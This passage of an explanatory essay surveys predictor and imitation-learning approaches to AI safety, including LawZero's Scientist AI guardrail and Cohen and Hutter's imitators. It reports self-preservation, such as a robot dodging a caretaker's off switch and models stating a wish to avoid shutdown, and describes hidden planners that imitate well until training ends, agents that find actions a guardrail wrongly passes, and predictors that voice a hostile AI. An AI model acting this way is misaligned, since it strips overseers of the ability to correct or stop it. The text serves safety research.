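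LawZero published a much more detailed theory in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the target of training as

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here *y* is a statement that may be true, *x* is the context and *D*ₙ is a fixed collection of *n* observations. *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, and it favours causal models with short descriptions. The result is the Bayesian posterior, which is those probabilities updated on the data. The posterior may be wrong if the data are poor, but it contains no preference about what happens next.

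Most of the training text would be the same as for an ordinary language model, but rewritten to record who wrote what. If an author wrote that the Earth is flat, the record becomes "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", with the source and date. That record is true even though the author was wrong. To explain the record, the predictor must also assign a probability to the Earth being flat. Many flat-Earth articles would then teach the model about the people who write them, without necessarily changing that probability. Users can later ask the model about the world itself, whereas an ordinary language model learns what people would write.

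For many questions about history, psychology or politics, almost all the data are things people said. The model has to learn what "it is true that" means from the few subjects with verified facts, and from how claims in other subjects fit together. Bengio and colleagues treat its ability to do this as an assumption that needs testing.

A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each one a probability and combines the results. People can inspect these steps, which should make a hidden goal easier to detect. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might still encode beliefs that never appear in the steps.

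### Keeping consequences out of training

To make the predictor consequence-blind, Bengio and colleagues fix the data before training starts. The effects of the model's answers must not influence that training run. Developers must not even choose between saved versions of the model based on how well each performed after release. They can record later events and add them to the data for a future run.

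The predictor still has to know that forecasts have effects, or it would be wrong about the flour. It therefore learns to answer questions such as "if the system published *q*, how likely would a shortage be?" A separate program, called the scaffold, then looks for a value that satisfies

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \text{the system publishes } q\big)$$

where *Q* is the trained predictor. Both 30% and 80% satisfy this at the shop, so the scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule that people can check. One option is to choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Another, from Fornasiere and colleagues, is to choose the forecast that commits least about the future, which at the shop is 30%.

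This lets people see the choice, which is an improvement on a score-seeker. But to judge which outcome does less harm, somebody has to specify which futures are better, a problem that Rubi and Johannes hoped oracles would avoid. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to these "if the system published" questions remains an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues express the lack of preference as a symmetry. In a simplified version of their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, kept between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

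But nothing in the set-up distinguishes left from right. If the predictor respects that symmetry, any pull towards 10 must come with an equal pull towards −10, so it can't guide the marker to 10 from every position. It could still guide the marker to 0, which stays in place when left and right swap. The protection this gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

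### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability that this has happened at any stage of training:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

If randomly initialised predictors were sorted into groups with similar training loss, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

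The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise flattery as manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors together. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The conclusion depends on *R* and *C*, which nobody can calculate directly. Testers could disprove that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is.

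The case for a small *C* is that nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. This seems the stronger half of the argument, although features that training does reward could still happen to correlate with danger. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors influencing one another. The prior's preference for short descriptions may also raise the same worry about simulators that applies to counterfactual oracles. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior that gave substantial weight to a hidden malicious agent would also predict harm from it, which would make a safety check based on that posterior more cautious.

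The experimental work is at an earlier stage. In a study listed by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. All of the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some disturbances imitated dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and others added random noise. Given examples in the prompt, the models could learn to tell the two apart.

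This is relevant to the village shop example, although it wasn't a test of the Scientist AI. A model that can recognise signs of training could behave like the reporter during training and like the score-seeker afterwards. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the Scientist AI's core components at scale.

### Using the predictor as a guardrail

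LawZero plans to use its predictor first to check the actions of other AI systems. Before an untrusted agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks the action if the increase reaches a set limit. For example, an action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so a limit of 0.5 would block it.

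Many small increases could add up to a large one, so Bengio and colleagues require a separate check on the whole series of decisions. Their comparison also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which may be false for a medical or emergency system. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that such a guardrail must forecast the human social world as well as the physical one, and that the 2025 proposal doesn't define how much its world model covers. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.

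### Does good prediction require a goal?

A good forecaster looks things up, runs experiments and decides which question to investigate next. Choosing these steps to improve accuracy looks like pursuing a goal, and more computing power would help with that goal, as it does with most others. A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's essay made this objection, warning that a powerful optimiser might gather knowledge and computers just to give the most accurate possible answer.

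Bengio and colleagues reply that the search can run in separate code that people can inspect. The system may use a tool only to reduce its error on the current question, and the component that selects tools isn't rewarded for effects on the world. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the Scientist AI wouldn't run experiments of its own. If two theories fit the past data equally well, it would average their predictions rather than test which is right. That removes one reason to seek resources, but people or other systems must then run the experiments that would decide between the theories.

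The component that proposes ideas could still search for arguments that fool the predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a clever agent may similarly find unusual actions that a guardrail wrongly judges safe, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. He suggests having the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is, and having the system reject a proposal when that estimate is too low. This helps with errors the predictor can recognise, but a confident error would still get through.

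### A predictor in a loop

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. Suppose a program controls the cup robot by listing possible actions, using the predictor to estimate each one's chance of filling the dishwasher, and carrying out the action with the highest chance. Even if the predictor reports its true estimates and has no goal involving cups, the combined system would still dodge the caretaker if that raised the chance of a full dishwasher.

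When the interviewer raised this criticism, Bengio accepted that a predictor can drive an agent in this way and said that LawZero plans to build one. The program would ask for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Action | Chance of a full dishwasher | Chance of a full dishwasher with the off switch still usable |
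|---|---|---|
| Let the caretaker reach the switch | 60% | 60% |
| Dodge the caretaker | 90% | 5% |

The added condition reverses the choice, but only because someone thought to include the off switch. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that holds up under optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say an imperfect definition is enough for their theorem, where it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. An imperfect definition is a much bigger problem for a loop that searches thousands of actions for the highest probability, because the search will tend to find the cases the definition missed. Bengio said in the interview that the mathematics behind the predictor can provide the same kind of guarantees for an agent, but the 2026 theory leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

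## How does an imitation learner work, and why might it not seek power?

An imitation learner, like the Scientist AI's predictor, learns to predict rather than to get results. It predicts what a demonstrator, usually a person, would do next, and then does it.

### Copying a person's choices

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Suppose a cleaner steers the cup robot by remote control for a month while the robot records its sensor readings and the cleaner's actions at each step. These recordings are called demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, notes that demonstrations can capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

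A model, usually a neural network, then takes a situation *s* and gives each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *s*). Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{i}\ln \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

where the sum covers every recorded pair of situation and action. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, so the model does best by giving each action the probability with which the cleaner really chose it. Suppose the recordings contain ten similar moments with a cup on an occupied desk, and the cleaner took the cup seven times and left it three times. If the model gives taking the cup a probability of *p*, these moments add −7 ln *p* − 3 ln(1 − *p*) to the loss. That comes to 6.93 at *p* = 0.5, 6.11 at 0.7 and 7.65 at 0.9. The trained robot therefore takes the cup 70% of the time, even if always taking it would fill the dishwasher sooner.

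Language models are first trained in much the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

### Why power earns an imitator nothing

Behavioural cloning removes the cup robot's reason to dodge the caretaker. The loss compares the model's probabilities with the cleaner's recorded choices, which nothing the robot does later can change. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from the robot's action through the world to its score.

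If the cleaner always let the caretaker reach the off switch, a model that gives dodging a 10% chance has a higher loss than one that gives it none. The same applies to hoarding spare batteries or keys, if the cleaner never did so. A robot trained to copy a cleaner who hoarded keys would hoard them too, so the safety of the design depends on whom it copies.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter, two of BoMAI's three designers, apply this reasoning to the worst case, in which an AI takes control and lets everyone die. A system that did this would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training, however, pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts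 such a catastrophe needs to give a plausible account of every step.

This argument gives good reason to think an imitator wouldn't cause human extinction, but weaker reason to think it wouldn't abuse power in smaller ways. Some people lie to get promoted, and a faithful copy of such a person would too. The argument no longer holds once developers optimise the imitator further for results. It also assumes that the system imitates people well in the situations it encounters, which may differ from those in the recordings.

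### How small mistakes build up

Suppose the robot clips a chair and arrives at a desk from an angle the cleaner never used. No recording covers this, so the robot is more likely to make another mistake. This process, called compounding error, takes the robot further from anything in the recordings with each mistake.

Ross and Bagnell published the standard worst-case bound in 2010. Let ε be the chance that the model errs at any one step in situations the demonstrator visits, and assume that after its first error it does everything wrong. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is at most *t*ε. Over an episode of *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

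$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\varepsilon=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.001, the sum is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step episode and about 500 in a 1,000-step episode.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the developers repeatedly run the trained policy, ask the expert for the correct action in each situation the policy reached, add the answers to the data and train again. The cleaner would look at the crooked approach to the desk and show the robot how to recover. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), this reduces the growth of the error from quadratic to linear in the length of the episode. With a bound of *T*ε, the 100-step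 episode would contain at most 0.1 wrong steps on average, though a bound that low requires mistakes the robot can recover from. In the original tests, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. The expert for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program rather than a person.

For years the *T*² bound was the usual reason for preferring methods that ask for corrections. Foster, Block and Misra revised this view in 2024. Rohatgi and colleagues state their result for *M* candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. After training on *n* complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

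$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *D* is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the imitator's distribution of whole episodes is from the demonstrator's. If somebody scores each episode between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most *D* below the demonstrator's. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, *D* is about 0.06. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the formula because of the choice of loss. The logarithms of the step probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits whole episodes rather than isolated steps.

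This assumes that the demonstrator is among the candidates, which may not hold, for instance because the network is too small to represent the person. Rohatgi and colleagues construct such a case, in which the best available candidate has a squared distance of at most ε² from the demonstrator, but training selects one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε²*T*. They prove that growth of this kind can occur with every training objective that adds up losses step by step. A different estimator avoids it, but takes too much computation to be practical.

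The problem also returns when the expert's feedback is noisy. In that case, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that learning from recordings alone can scale exponentially with the number of steps, while learning that can include requests for feedback along the way scales only polynomially.

Accumulating errors are a harder problem for robots that choose how far to move a joint than for those that pick actions from a list. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and others that changing the learning procedure can't prevent exponential growth of errors in such settings. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that even in a smooth world without chance, the lost performance can grow in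 proportion to 2ᵀε.

Modern robots reduce this growth with action chunks, choosing several actions from one observation. With chunks of *k* actions, the factor is at most proportional to (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*). Leaving out constants, the bound for 20 steps is about a million for single actions and 121 for chunks of ten. Lazzati and colleagues found that the same bound applies to a delayed policy, which chooses each action from an observation made *k* steps earlier. The older observation helps because fewer errors had built up when the robot made it. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%.

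Part of that gain has a different cause. The human demonstrators paused for several steps before pulling open a drawer, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy that receives only the present moment as input has no record of how long it has waited, so it copies the pause badly.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most of this theory assumes that the world resets after each episode, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) wanted guarantees for a world that never resets. Their example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email and can't restart a relationship with a client. Their imitator begins with no demonstrations and learns as it works. At each step, it does the following:

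1. It holds a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each candidate π starts with a prior weight *w*(π) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. A candidate gives a probability to each action, given everything that has happened so far.
2. It multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probabilities that the candidate gave to the actions the demonstrator actually chose, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
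3. It ranks the candidates by weight and retains the plausible ones. Candidate number *n* stays if

$$w_n\ge\alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_n)$$

where α is a small number that the designers choose.

4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any retained candidate gives it.
5. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, written θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

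Suppose the cup robot is next to a half-full cup when the caretaker appears in the doorway. It can take the cup, leave it or block the doorway. It has three candidate models of the cleaner, and α is 0.1.

| | Current weight | Take the cup | Leave the cup | Block the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Candidate C | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
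| Imitator | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

Candidate C stays on the list because 0.12 is more than 0.1 × 1. The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.30, so it asks the cleaner the remaining 70% of the time. A standard Bayesian predictor would average the candidates by weight and give blocking the doorway a probability of 0.12 × 0.70, or 8.4%. The imitator takes the minimum instead, which rules out blocking the doorway, because it's enough for one plausible candidate to give that action zero probability.

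Now suppose that A is correct. The robot takes the cup on its own with probability 0.20. It asks with probability 0.70, and the cleaner then takes the cup with probability 0.70, which adds 0.49. The total is 0.69, very close to the cleaner's own 0.70. If the robot asks and the cleaner takes the cup, the weights become 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, and C drops off the list, leaving A and B. The next time this situation arises, the minimums are 0.50, 0.30 and 0, and the robot asks only 20% of the time. C also drops off if the cleaner leaves the cup.

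### What the theorems guarantee

Let *w*\* be the prior weight of the true demonstrator, |*A*| the number of available actions and θₜ the chance of asking at step *t*. The bound on asking is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w^*}+12\Big)$$

Since the sum of the cubes is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if θₜ were 1/√*t*, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in its first million. In general, the expected number of questions in the first *t* steps is at most *s*^(1/3) *t*^(2/3).

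The imitator could still go wrong if the true demonstrator dropped off the list. The chance that the true demonstrator stays on the list forever is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w^*}$$

As long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among those the imitator considers plausible, the imitator never chooses an action with higher probability than the demonstrator would. With probability θ, it instead asks the demonstrator to choose. Including those cases, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, so the imitator won't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Over many steps these factors multiply, but their product grows slowly because θ shrinks.

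For events that the demonstrator might cause but probably wouldn't, let *B* be something that could happen in the first *t* steps, such as a fire, and let *P*_d(*B*) be its probability if the demonstrator acted throughout. Let *E* be the event that the true demonstrator always stays on the list. The probability that both *B* and *E* happen when the imitator is running then satisfies

$$P_i(B\cap E)\le\frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_d(B)}-3\ln\ln\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_d(B)^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^{3}}$$

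As the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, this limit falls to zero. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one doesn't assume a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues think this matters because people already keep most catastrophes very unlikely, so an imitator that does the same also avoids disasters nobody has thought to score.

But the limit falls extremely slowly as *P*_d(*B*) shrinks, because *P*_d(*B*) appears only inside logarithms. Suppose the cup robot's three candidates started with equal weights. The formula guarantees that the probability of *B* and *E* together stays below 1% over 100 steps only if the cleaner's own chance of causing *B* is below about 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰. Even then, there could be up to a 30% chance that the true model drops off the list. A smaller α would reduce that chance but increase both *s* and the limit on asking.

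The algorithm did much better than this in a simulation. An employee of a travel agency picks restaurants for three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 candidate models. A client quits if the recommendations look clearly wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee for a choice about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients want a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator did so for roughly 4% of requests. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit *s* in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The guarantee is therefore far too loose to predict the algorithm's behavior, although the simulation was an easy case because the true model was certain to be on the list.

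### What the guarantees assume and cost

The theorems' biggest assumption is that the true demonstrator is one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues accept that any computer model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. They find it plausible that if the closest candidate rarely causes a disaster, the imitator will rarely cause one either, but they haven't proved it.

The designers must also set α a few orders of magnitude below *w*\*, which they can only estimate. The bound on unlikely events assumes that the world and the demonstrator react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. A client who writes differently after learning that a machine sends the emails would break this assumption.

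The candidates could include every computer program that describes a policy, with shorter programs getting more weight. Limiting the list to programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input makes the imitator computable, but nobody could run so many programs at every step. The bound on how often the imitator asks for help also grows quickly as *w*\*, the true demonstrator's prior weight, shrinks. Since α must be smaller than *w*\*, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/*w*\*, so dividing that weight by ten makes the bound at least 10,000 times larger.

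Paul Christiano argued that the imitator sometimes can't avoid asking a large number of questions. In a discussion of Cohen's post about the algorithm, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he described *N* equally weighted candidates and *N* decisions. At each decision, one candidate disagrees with all the others. That candidate is usually wrong, but at one decision it is the true demonstrator, and all the others recommend the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time, which takes 1/*w*\* questions. Christiano thought *w*\* was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person.

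Cohen agreed about this case, and said his own bound was even worse, but found the case far-fetched. He argued that most wrong candidates would fail early, since at least half of those that start with more weight than the truth would mispredict even the first paragraph the imitator saw. The demonstrator could also act alone at first, which would eliminate many candidates before the imitator took over. Christiano replied that the dangerous candidates are the ones that predict well for a long time and err only when an error is to their advantage, as in the argument about malign priors, so early failures among the other candidates would not remove them.

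Another participant sketched an algorithm for demonstrators who never act at random, in which the number of questions depends mainly on the total weight of dangerous candidates divided by the weight of the true one. Nobody knows that ratio. Cohen expected it to be manageable, because a dangerous candidate has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, which should make it more complicated than the true one. Christiano thought the ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because a small difference in length between two very long programs makes an enormous difference in weight.

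Present-day training also produces one network rather than a weighted list of candidates, and one commenter thought most of the danger lay in the ways that gradient descent differs from the ideal updating in the theorems. Developers can approximate the list more easily by training several networks and handing control to the demonstrator when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer combined this rule with a check on how far the imitator's action was from the demonstrator's, and found the imitator more robust. The rule works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. If they all learned from the same recordings, they may all make the same mistake, and the demonstrator would not be given control.

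## Where do imitation learners fail?

Even a perfect copy of a person could be dangerous, because people seek power too and a computer can run the copy faster than human speed. Real imitators are also imperfect. They make small mistakes that build up over an episode, and they may learn a person's skills without the person's values or predict someone other than the person their designers intended.

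### A faithful copy of an ambitious person

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators are safe partly because no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A critic replied online that this may be only because nobody has been able to. There is no record of what a person does with the means to rule everyone, so an imitator with those means would have to extrapolate. The critic expects that at least a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and keep it.

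A defender answered that most people who receive $10 million invest it sensibly rather than gamble it on a chance of $10 trillion. The defender argued that a good imitator would share that caution, and that many imitators would exist at once, which would limit what any one could do. The critic agreed about the caution but still thought imitators would be safe mainly because they would be weak.

The critic seems to be right about what the evidence can show. Suppose the cleaner who trained the cup robot never took money from a desk, but every drawer in the office was locked. An honest cleaner and a dishonest one would be equally likely to produce those recordings, so the recordings can't show what a faithful copy would do with an open drawer.

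### Faster than the original, and more numerous

In a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether imitators could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He proposed recording a household of willing people as they responded at a keyboard to whatever appeared on a screen, training a model on their responses, and running many fast copies. The copies would earn money, write software and monitor risky projects. Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion copies would be enough, since there would be one for every person who might need watching, and thought he could perhaps be persuaded that 1,000 would be enough.

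A million copies running at 100 times human speed do 100 million years of human work in a year. Nobody in the household ever controlled anything close to that much labor, so the recordings don't show how they would use it.

One commenter objected that people are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, but that groups which gain power often turn against everyone else. He expected the copies to become a clique hostile to real humans. Cohen answered that whoever runs the copies has "a dictator's dream", because they control everything the copies observe, can watch them constantly, and can make them happy with little computing time. Another participant worried that maintaining such a regime might corrupt the people who ran it, in which case the design would have moved the problem of power from the machine to its owners.

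A copy's circumstances also differ from the original's. It can't get a hug, someone can duplicate it, and it may work out that it is a copy. The household never faced any of this, so the model has to extrapolate how its members would react, and some people would panic in that position. Cohen's design returns unfamiliar decisions to the household, much as BoMAI hands some episodes to its mentor.

High speed makes that harder. Real people can't read everything a fast copy has done, so when it asks for their help, they might review only its last hundred actions before choosing the next one. The model therefore learns to imitate someone who remembers nothing of the project between steps and works from notes. Cohen accepted this description and withdrew his suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook, but he thought they could still do most of the jobs he had in mind.

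### No better than the demonstrator

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that superhuman results usually come from carrying out human actions faster and more consistently. For example, the cup robot has no reason to take a short cut through the kitchen if the cleaner it imitates never found it.

An imitator might still go further by copying how people learn. If it could reproduce the way a scientist develops ideas over several years, its designers could let it continue. One sceptic questioned this with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a chess program that improved by playing against itself. The sceptic asked whether an imitator that had studied AlphaZero's progress from a beginner's rating to 2500, about grandmaster level, could reach 3500 by imitation alone, without the training that produced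 the improvement. Anyone who doubts that it could needs to explain why imitation would work better for scientific discovery.

The limit matters for safety because other developers may build something stronger. A commenter on Cohen's post argued that a safe imitator needs an accurate model of human values, while a dangerous agent only needs to know that people would oppose it, so the dangerous agent might be built first. Cohen replied that an agent can't take over the world without understanding how people think strategically, so the two projects need similar amounts of data, and a careful team with more computers could build the safe imitator first.

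The other participant gave the example of an email meant to trick someone into revealing a password. An agent with a perfect model of the target could test thousands of messages on it, while an imitator with a perfect model of its demonstrator has only the demonstrator's rough idea of the target. Cohen agreed that the agent would do better, but thought human-level skill might be enough if the careful team had enough copies.

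### Human planning with other goals

David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a competent imitator of human decisions must reproduce the process behind them, including planning. The danger is that excellent planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, with its shortcuts and lapses of attention. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Krueger described a neural network that suddenly learns to plan and might be dangerous until it learns the limits that people put on planning.

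Another commenter pointed out that a few puzzles are enough to show that people pursue goals, while it takes a great deal of data to show what all those goals are. The household might care that its experiences are real but never need to say so. An imitator trained on its recordings might then not learn that it is wrong to put everyone in a virtual world without telling them.

Cohen replied that the recordings quickly rule out the worst cases. A demonstrator who was a superhuman planner with almost any goal would have tried something like taking over the world, and the recordings contain no such attempt. The remaining hypotheses describe someone who plans roughly as people do, for goals close to theirs. Cohen and Hutter add that a model must explain the whole dataset, and that "a human, except in three situations where the actions are optimal" is a more cumbersome explanation than "a human".

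This is a good answer to a planner that acts on its goals during training. It doesn't cover one that deliberately imitates well until training ends, a possibility that Hubinger and others described in 2019. Cohen and Hutter reply separately that such a network must contain a part that predicts what the human would do, and that during training the hidden planner's only useful contribution is to approve that part's output. A component that always answered "yes" would work as well, so they argue that training should tend to gradually remove the planner.

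Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The planner and the predictor might share some parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and training would then preserve those parameters because they help with prediction. They still expect the planning ability to fade in that case, much as a network that identifies both pictures and music would get worse at music if its training continued with only pictures.

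### Predicting the wrong author

A language model begins as an imitator of everyone who wrote its training text, and the prompt determines whom it imitates. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat such a model as a predictor of the text most likely to follow the prompt if the prompt appeared somewhere in the world. They think the safest way to use it is to ask for useful things that humans would write. But a request for very capable work may lead it to predict an AI's writing rather than a human's.

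They illustrate this with chess. In 1990 the likeliest explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that two exceptional people had played it. By 2022 it was almost certain that a computer had. The same reasoning applies to an exceptionally good piece of research. If *x* is the text described in the prompt, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an AI wrote it:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid x)}{P(\text{human}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{AI})}{P(x\mid\text{human})}$$

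Suppose the model expects AI systems to have written 1% of the papers on some subject. If the prompt describes an ordinary paper, with features about equally common in AI and human papers, the chance that an AI wrote it stays at 1%. But if the prompt describes a breakthrough that would appear in one AI paper in ten and only one human paper in 100,000, the odds become 1/99 × 10,000, or about 101 to 1 in favour of an AI. The model then continues the text as it expects an AI would.

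If the model predicts that a capable AI author is likely to be hostile, it may write what a hostile AI would write to manipulate its readers. This can do harm even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries to say exactly what a malign superintelligence would say, and whose advice nobody should follow. The failure can occur even if the training text contains no writing by such an AI, as long as the model gives some probability to one existing. Unlike the hidden planner failure, it can also occur in a model that has no goals and predicts exactly as its designers intended.

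Cohen and Hutter respond to a related scenario, in which an imitator treats its recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story until it conquers the world. They argue that human novelists can't write a plan that would actually conquer the world, so a good imitation of a novelist won't produce one. This argument works when the predicted author is a person, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about prompts whose most likely author isn't human.

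### Asking for a world without AI

A prompt can only supply observations, and a superintelligent AI could have faked them. This weakens the fix of describing a world in which few people could have built an advanced AI. Such a prompt might contain news reports of a disaster that destroyed the chip factories, or of a nuclear war that left some safety researchers free to work for decades.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that such an AI already exists and would fake whatever the prompt describes, and 1 in a million to the war and the research together. The AI is then about 100 times as likely an explanation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is unsafe to ask for anything less likely than such an AI.

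Researchers could instead split a large project into modest requests that a person could plausibly have fulfilled. But they couldn't feed one answer into the next request, because a year's research appearing overnight would itself suggest that a person didn't write it. Each request also adds another chance of failure. If each has an independent probability *p* of getting a hostile author, the first will appear after about 1/*p* requests on average.

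Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns to predict only human authors. But a few missed documents would be counterexamples, and a superintelligent AI could persuade people to write text that serves its goals. Training only on text from before AI became capable reduces the danger, but excludes everything written since.

As a fallback, Hubinger and colleagues suggest requesting only work that a person could have produced. This limits the imitator to human-level ability, and its safety depends on that limit. They think that techniques of this kind might reach slightly beyond human level, but that developers will need other methods to go further.

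Hubinger and colleagues also give an example of a model that appeared to predict an AI author. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by stating that an AI had written it. They point out that OpenAI had trained the model further to follow instructions, which might have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI. The example is therefore weak evidence about pure imitators.

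### What language models learn from texts about AI

Most experiments on language models don't show what imitation alone produces. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the leading models start from a purely predictive base policy, usually called the base model, which developers then train further by reinforcement learning. An experiment has to test the base model to isolate the effects of imitation.

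In 2022 Perez and colleagues questioned language models about their goals. They reported that larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and that training on human feedback could increase the stated wish to avoid shutdown. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reused their questions about survival on models that reason before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, although it often questioned whether the preference was real. No other model in the study consistently showed this pattern. All these reasoning models had received further training after pretraining. A model's stated wishes may also differ from what it would do.

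Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested base models directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied what the training text contained about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages, about AIs in high-stakes situations.

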